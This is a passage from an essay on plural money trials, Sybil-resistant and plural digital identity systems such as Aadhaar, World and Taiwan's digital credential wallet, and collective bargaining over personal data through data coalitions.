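RadicalxChange's guide lists two trials of plural money, neither in Taiwan. Both took place in 2024 at "pop-up villages", where people interested in technology lived together for a month. Members put $20 into a common fund and received 100 units of a currency called Edges. Each could withdraw up to $100 from the fund, but everyone understood that doing so would betray the group's trust.

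In the first trial, in California, nearly 100 of up to 1,000 residents held the currency. Randaccio (2024), who helped run the trial, reports in *Edges* that about half of all transfers were thanks for something already done. Randaccio estimates, mainly by comparing payments with normal prices, that a unit rose in value from 20 cents to at least $1. Passengers paid 1 or 2 units for rides across town that would have cost about $10 on Uber. These payments are weak evidence of the unit's value, since people often give their neighbours a lift for free. One ride to the airport cost 4 units and another cost 50.

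The second trial, in Thailand, used a simpler tax than Prewitt's. A member who sent 1 unit to an outsider paid another unit to the community bank. Members voted to spend the bank's money on rewards, including 25 units for anyone who sold something at the village market and 25 for helping clean up after a flood. According to RadicalxChange's *Edges 2.0*, almost nobody exchanged the currency for ordinary money, and the organisers credit the tax. But with $20 at stake for a month, few people had much reason to cash out even without the tax.

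The main difficulty was that there wasn't enough to buy. The organisers want to spend more from the community bank next time to attract sellers. They would also like to accept larger deposits, which might bring the scheme under banking rules.

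## Proving who takes part and bargaining over data

Someone who votes under ten names in a quadratic vote gets ten times the credits, and false accounts can drain a matching pool. Posing as several people in this way is called a false-identity attack, or Sybil attack. To prevent it, quadratic voting and funding both need a way to check that each account belongs to a different person.

### What an identity system must do

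In Plurality's *Identity and Personhood*, Tang, Weyl and their co-authors argue that an identity system must establish who someone is and protect the information it uses to do so. These aims conflict because proving something usually means revealing it. A password, for example, works only while nobody else knows it, but its owner has to disclose it at every login.

Government documents are weak proof of identity and protect privacy poorly. They often trace back to a birth certificate that a single doctor signed, and people use the same number in so many places that it can't stay secret. The United States created Social Security numbers in the 1930s to run a pension scheme. By the 1960s many agencies and companies were asking for them, which made it possible to profile people across unrelated parts of their lives. The "sign in with" buttons of the large technology companies draw on much richer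 evidence, but they let the company see which other sites its users log into.

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, records a photograph, both irises and all ten fingerprints. More than 99% of Indians have enrolled, and Tang and co-authors credit it with reaching marginalised communities. They object that people repeatedly confirm their identity with a fingerprint, which lets the administrators track what those people do. Activists worry about how this could affect India's Muslims.

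Worldcoin, now called World, scans a person's irises once, stores a scrambled code and opens an account. That protects privacy better, but because nobody checks the eyes again, the owner can sell the account or a thief can use it. The scan also proves only that the owner is a unique human, but most services need to know more, such as age or citizenship. If artificial intelligence and advanced printing ever produce convincing fake eyes, the whole system fails at once.

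### How plural identity works

Plural identity relies on many witnesses instead of one register. A school, doctor, employer or friend confirms a single fact they already know about a person and signs the statement digitally so that nobody can alter it. The person keeps these statements. Whoever needs to check a fact decides which witnesses to trust and how many to require, so a library might accept one while a lender might want five.

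The holder can use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a claim is true without revealing the statements behind it. Suppose a city holds an online vote for adult residents. A woman's school and doctor have signed statements of her date of birth, and her bank and electricity company have signed statements of her address. Her phone sends the city a proof that two witnesses the city accepts have confirmed she is over 18 and two have confirmed she lives in the city. The city doesn't learn her name, birthday, street or bank.

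It must still stop her from voting twice. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, Buterin (2025) describes a method that some passport-based systems use, as does World, which had passed 10 million users by June 2025. Her phone holds a secret number, and a public register holds a scrambled version of it. For each vote or website, the phone mixes the secret with that application's name to make a code. She gets the same code whenever she returns to this ballot, so a second vote is obvious. Her code is different everywhere else, and nobody can link the codes to each other.

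If a user loses her phone, three of five chosen friends or institutions could restore her access. *Decentralized Society* (Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, 2022) suggests relying on her communities instead. The system would pick some of them at random, such as her employer, church and sports club, and restore her access if members from a large enough majority of those communities agreed. She would not have to update a list of guardians, and no single circle of friends could take over her account.

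The three authors propose recording memberships in non-transferable tokens, which they call "soulbound". Tang welcomed the proposal in *All aboard the SBTs express*, a post for PDIS, the digital innovation office that Tang ran in Taiwan's cabinet. Tang's main practical example was a person abroad who wants to join a country's public consultation but has no local phone number, visa or identity card. People who belong to the same communities as that person could vouch for them.

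### Vouching for people does not count them

The register in the voting example must contain each person exactly once. The woman's witnesses each know that she is an adult or that she lives in the city, but they can't guarantee that she is registered only once, because they don't know whether she has a second account vouched for by different witnesses.

Suppose a city requires signed statements from two institutions confirming a resident's address before she can vote. If six institutions will each sign only one statement for her, and they don't compare records, she can divide them into three pairs and vote three times. Requiring four statements would limit her to one vote, because she would need eight to vote twice, but it would also exclude residents who can get fewer than four.

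Buterin acknowledges the difficulty in his 2024 review of the book, writing that voting and basic income seem to need community-wide agreement on who the members are. His best example of a way round it is Circles, a digital currency. Anyone can open as many accounts as they like, and each account creates one coin an hour. But users accept coins only from accounts they are linked to through a chain of people who trust each other, so someone who opens a thousand fake accounts gets coins that strangers refuse. This can work for money because each person can decide separately whose coins to accept, whereas a vote has to produce one total that everybody accepts.

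In the 2025 essay, Buterin argues against limiting each person to exactly one identity. People with only one account per service can't keep a separate pseudonym. Even with zero-knowledge proofs, a government or employer that forces them to reveal the secret number can see everything they have done. One-per-person registers also contain errors because stateless people have no passport, dual citizens have two, and a hostile government could print millions.

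He would prefer to let people hold several identities, at a total cost that rises with the square of the number, so that ten cost a hundred times as much as one. He chose the square to match quadratic funding, under which a project that receives $1 from each of 100 accounts ends up with $10,000. If the first identity cost $1, 100 identities would also cost $10,000, so an attacker who bought them to collect the funding would lose money. The protection depends on the amounts, though. If each account gave $10, the project would receive $100,000 and the attack would be very profitable. The idea is worse for a public ballot, because giving everyone an equal budget of credits is supposed to prevent people from buying extra votes at any price.

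Buterin thinks plural identity comes close to his ideal, because each additional form of identification is harder to get than the last. Many websites already work this way, accepting a Google account, a phone number or a passport. He warns that the benefit disappears if any one form reaches nearly everyone, because services can then require it. He also concedes that systems built on personal ties have trouble growing, and suggests using passports or iris scans to get them started. The plural system would then depend, at least at first, on the kind of register it was meant to replace.

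### Cheating, isolation and exposure

Weyl and colleagues argue that a sensible buyer won't pay much for someone's account, because the seller's friends and communities can restore the seller's access, and the seller could take the account back the next day. This doesn't deter renting, since someone who wants a vote needs the account for only ten minutes and doesn't care who controls it afterwards.

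Witnesses can also be dishonest. If conference badges count as evidence that someone is a real person, dishonest organizers can sell them, and someone who pays enough bribes can fake an entire social life. Weyl and colleagues call this one of the most important problems for future research. They suggest relying on groups whose members meet repeatedly, having attendees confirm each other's presence so that a briber must pay many people, and rewarding informers.

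The closest thing to a working version of plural identity is Gitcoin Passport, now Human Passport, which adds up many weak signals into one score. EthSystems' *Resilient Plural Identity* cites it as a model but cautions that such signals are easy to forge in bulk. Gitcoin's experience supports this warning, since fake donors got past the identity check in the rounds that Giveth ran in 2025.

Tang and co-authors expect artificial intelligence to make the older systems worse, because it can imitate people and infer private facts from public ones. They argue that a mix of meetings, messages and institutional records is safer, since a single technical advance is unlikely to defeat all of it. This argument is reasonable for records that people made in person years ago, but less convincing for recovering a lost account, where Weyl and colleagues would accept a conversation as proof of identity.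 A cloned voice on the phone might fool three out of five friends. Buterin adds that software can already link a person's pseudonyms through word choice and posting times, and that 33 yes-or-no facts are enough to single out anyone on Earth.

Verifying people through their ties works less well for those who have few. Tang and co-authors calculate that 300 large institutions could verify the whole world if everyone had ties to 100 of them, because two strangers would almost always have at least five in common. A newcomer with ties to ten would share only about three with the average stranger. The chapter begins with a story about Mulu, who flees a climate disaster and is admitted to Europe at once because 76 sources confirm that she built schools, 41 testimonials support her character and 34 government agencies have endorsed her work. A refugee who had kept to herself would presumably have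 to wait. However, a central register can exclude people completely, whereas someone without papers may still have neighbours who can vouch for them.

The tokens also reveal who knows whom. Weyl and colleagues began with public tokens because they are simpler to build, but admit that putting everything on a blockchain would expose too much. Officials or lenders could use the tokens to discriminate against a disliked group, and attackers could use them to find its members.

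Cryptography offers a partial remedy. A person can prove to a recipient that "either I have this credential or I hold your private key". The recipient knows that nobody else has the key, and so believes that the person has the credential. If the recipient forwards the proof, others can't tell which half is true.

But people can gain influence by hiding their group memberships, because the discount for connected voters doesn't apply to hidden ones. The paper suggests they may reveal their memberships anyway to have a say inside each group, but acknowledges that this motive won't reliably balance the motive to hide them.

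### Taiwan's chip card and digital wallet

Taiwan's government first tried a central solution, a chip-based national identity card that would have identified its holder both in person and online. The cabinet approved the card in August 2019 and planned to start issuing it in October 2020. Critics feared leaks of personal data. Legislators from all parties asked for a pause, and the cabinet suspended the card in 2021, according to the Interior Ministry's account in 台灣好新聞's *傳數位身分證喊卡仍耗10億公帑* (2026).

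The ministry is still paying for the printing equipment in instalments, which run until 2030 and total NT$1.097 billion, as 報新聞's *數位身分證暫緩仍年付4800多萬* (2026) reports from a legislative hearing that November. Wang Hung-wei, a legislator, asked whether anyone had taken responsibility. The ministry denies wasting the money and points out that the machines are intact. The interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, said the card could return only after Taiwan had set up its Personal Data Protection Commission, found new ways to prevent forgery and reached agreement in the legislature and among the public.

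Meanwhile, the Ministry of Digital Affairs was developing a wallet app. *113-116數位創新關鍵基礎建設計畫*, a set of ministry slides by 黃, describes a 2023 prototype that turned the state's existing mobile certificate into a credential people could carry in a digital wallet. The ministry published its first wallet design in March 2024, while Tang was still minister.

Agencies, universities and companies sign digital versions of documents they already provide, so the wallet issues no new identity document, according to the project's revised plan, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位憑證公共基礎建設計畫* (2025). The holder stores these versions on a phone and chooses which fields to show, and the organisation checking them can confirm that nobody has changed them. The ministry does not store personal data in a central database, but it keeps a list of approved issuers and checkers and uses a public blockchain to make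 that list hard to tamper with.

By December 2025, people could use the wallet instead of a physical card to collect parcels at the convenience-store chains 7-Eleven and FamilyMart (Shengti, *No need to bring out ID when picking up goods from supermarkets!*, 2025). Graduates can also store their diplomas in it (Digital Credential Management Center, *User Guide for the Digital Credential Wallet*, 2026).

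The plan sets modest targets of five connected organisations in 2026 and 15 by 2028, and an app-store rating of 2 out of 5 in 2026 and 3 in 2028. It sets no target for the number of users. Because of budget cuts in 2025, the ministry dropped other parts of the programme and extended the timetable by a year. The wallet should cost about NT$589 million over five years, roughly half the cost of the card that was never issued. The organisations that the ministry consulted shared a concern about security.

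Privacy protection is also less advanced than some descriptions suggest. Buterin wrote in June 2025 that a Taiwanese government identity project uses zero-knowledge proofs. The 2023 prototype used them, but the plan the cabinet approved that November lists them as a feature still to be added. Choosing which fields to show already hides a good deal, but a shop can still see any field the shopper shows, such as a name.

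The wallet puts part of plural identity into practice. It accepts documents from several issuers, lets holders choose what to disclose and keeps the data with them. But only approved organisations can vouch for someone, so a neighbour cannot, and the most useful documents still come from the state. Relying on the state is an advantage for voting, because the state already tries to give each citizen one identity. The Presidential Hackathon, however, still identified voters by email address and phone number in its 2026 ballot.

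### Why people would bargain over data together

Most personal data involves more than one person. When a friend vouches for someone's address, both reveal that they know each other. A message involves a sender and a recipient, and a genetic test reveals information about the patient's relatives. Tang and co-authors therefore doubt that privacy can mean individual ownership. They borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity", under which information should stay in the setting for which people intended it. Weyl and colleagues cite the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example of what goes wrong, since it largely involved Facebook users giving away information about their friends.

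Shared data also makes individuals weak negotiators. If a company trains a model on a million people's records, losing one person's records makes almost no difference, so the company has no reason to pay that person or change its terms. It can often learn much the same things from the person's friends. The company would have a reason to negotiate if 300,000 people withdrew their records together.

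A data coalition tries to create that second situation. Its members authorise it to decide who may use their data. In the version that Weyl and colleagues sketch, each member holds a membership token, and the data stays closed unless all members, or a large enough majority, consent. AI developers would then compete for access, and the members could set conditions as well as a price. The paper separates the rights to see data, change it and profit from it, so a coalition could let a hospital run calculations on its members' records without handing over a copy.

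The members also have to divide the income. Equal shares are simple, but they underpay people with rare and valuable records, who may then leave. Paying by value keeps them, but somebody has to measure the value of each record. A member who leaves can forbid future uses of their data, but that doesn't undo its effect on models already trained on it.

A data coalition gets its authority from its members. In a data trust, by contrast, trustees manage the data and owe a legal duty to the people it describes, who needn't vote on anything. Tang and co-authors also mention "mediators of individual data", a term from Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier for medium-sized bodies that would handle data matters for people who don't have time to.

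Either arrangement has bargaining power only if it can withhold data. A coalition can't bargain over data its members have already given away by accepting an app's terms of service, and a member who quietly sells the same messages undercuts the other members.

### Coalitions and data sharing in Taiwan

LASS, a network of volunteers who build cheap air-quality sensors and publish the readings, is the Taiwanese group closest to a coalition. It was among the hackathon's winners in 2021, and its project later became part of a Ministry of Digital Affairs programme, according to 總統盃黑客松. Tang and Weyl count such teams as data coalitions. The volunteers' influence came from publishing the data, which embarrasses officials whose own readings look better. They had nothing to withhold and no income to share. Air readings also raise fewer privacy problems than medical records or private messages, so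 LASS offers little evidence about whether a coalition could manage those.

The hackathon encourages good handling of data rather than bargaining over it. In 2026 its judges could add up to 5% to a proposal's first-stage score if the team had thought about data governance. The organisers also help the 20 shortlisted teams get unpublished government data. When an agency refuses for legal or security reasons, the organisers look for a substitute, such as anonymised or simulated records. They negotiate on behalf of the teams that want to use the data, and the people the data describes take no part.

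MyData, a state platform, asks each person for consent to share their records. 中央社's *數發部MyData助攻 苗栗便民服務再升級* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 38 services on Miaoli County's website, including registration for public childcare, could fetch an applicant's records through MyData. This saves people from collecting paper certificates, but each applicant can only say yes or no, and those who say no have to collect the certificates themselves.

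Health insurance records would give a coalition much more bargaining power, because Taiwan's compulsory scheme covers almost everyone and researchers value the database highly. In August 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled that people must be able to object when the government lets others use their records for purposes beyond the insurance itself. It also called for independent supervision of personal data, and gave the authorities three years to make the changes. In November 2026 officials were still waiting for the Personal Data Protection Commission to open. Each patient has an individual right to object, and one refusal hardly affects a database of 23 million people, but a patients' association whose members agreed to refuse together could use that right to demand better terms.
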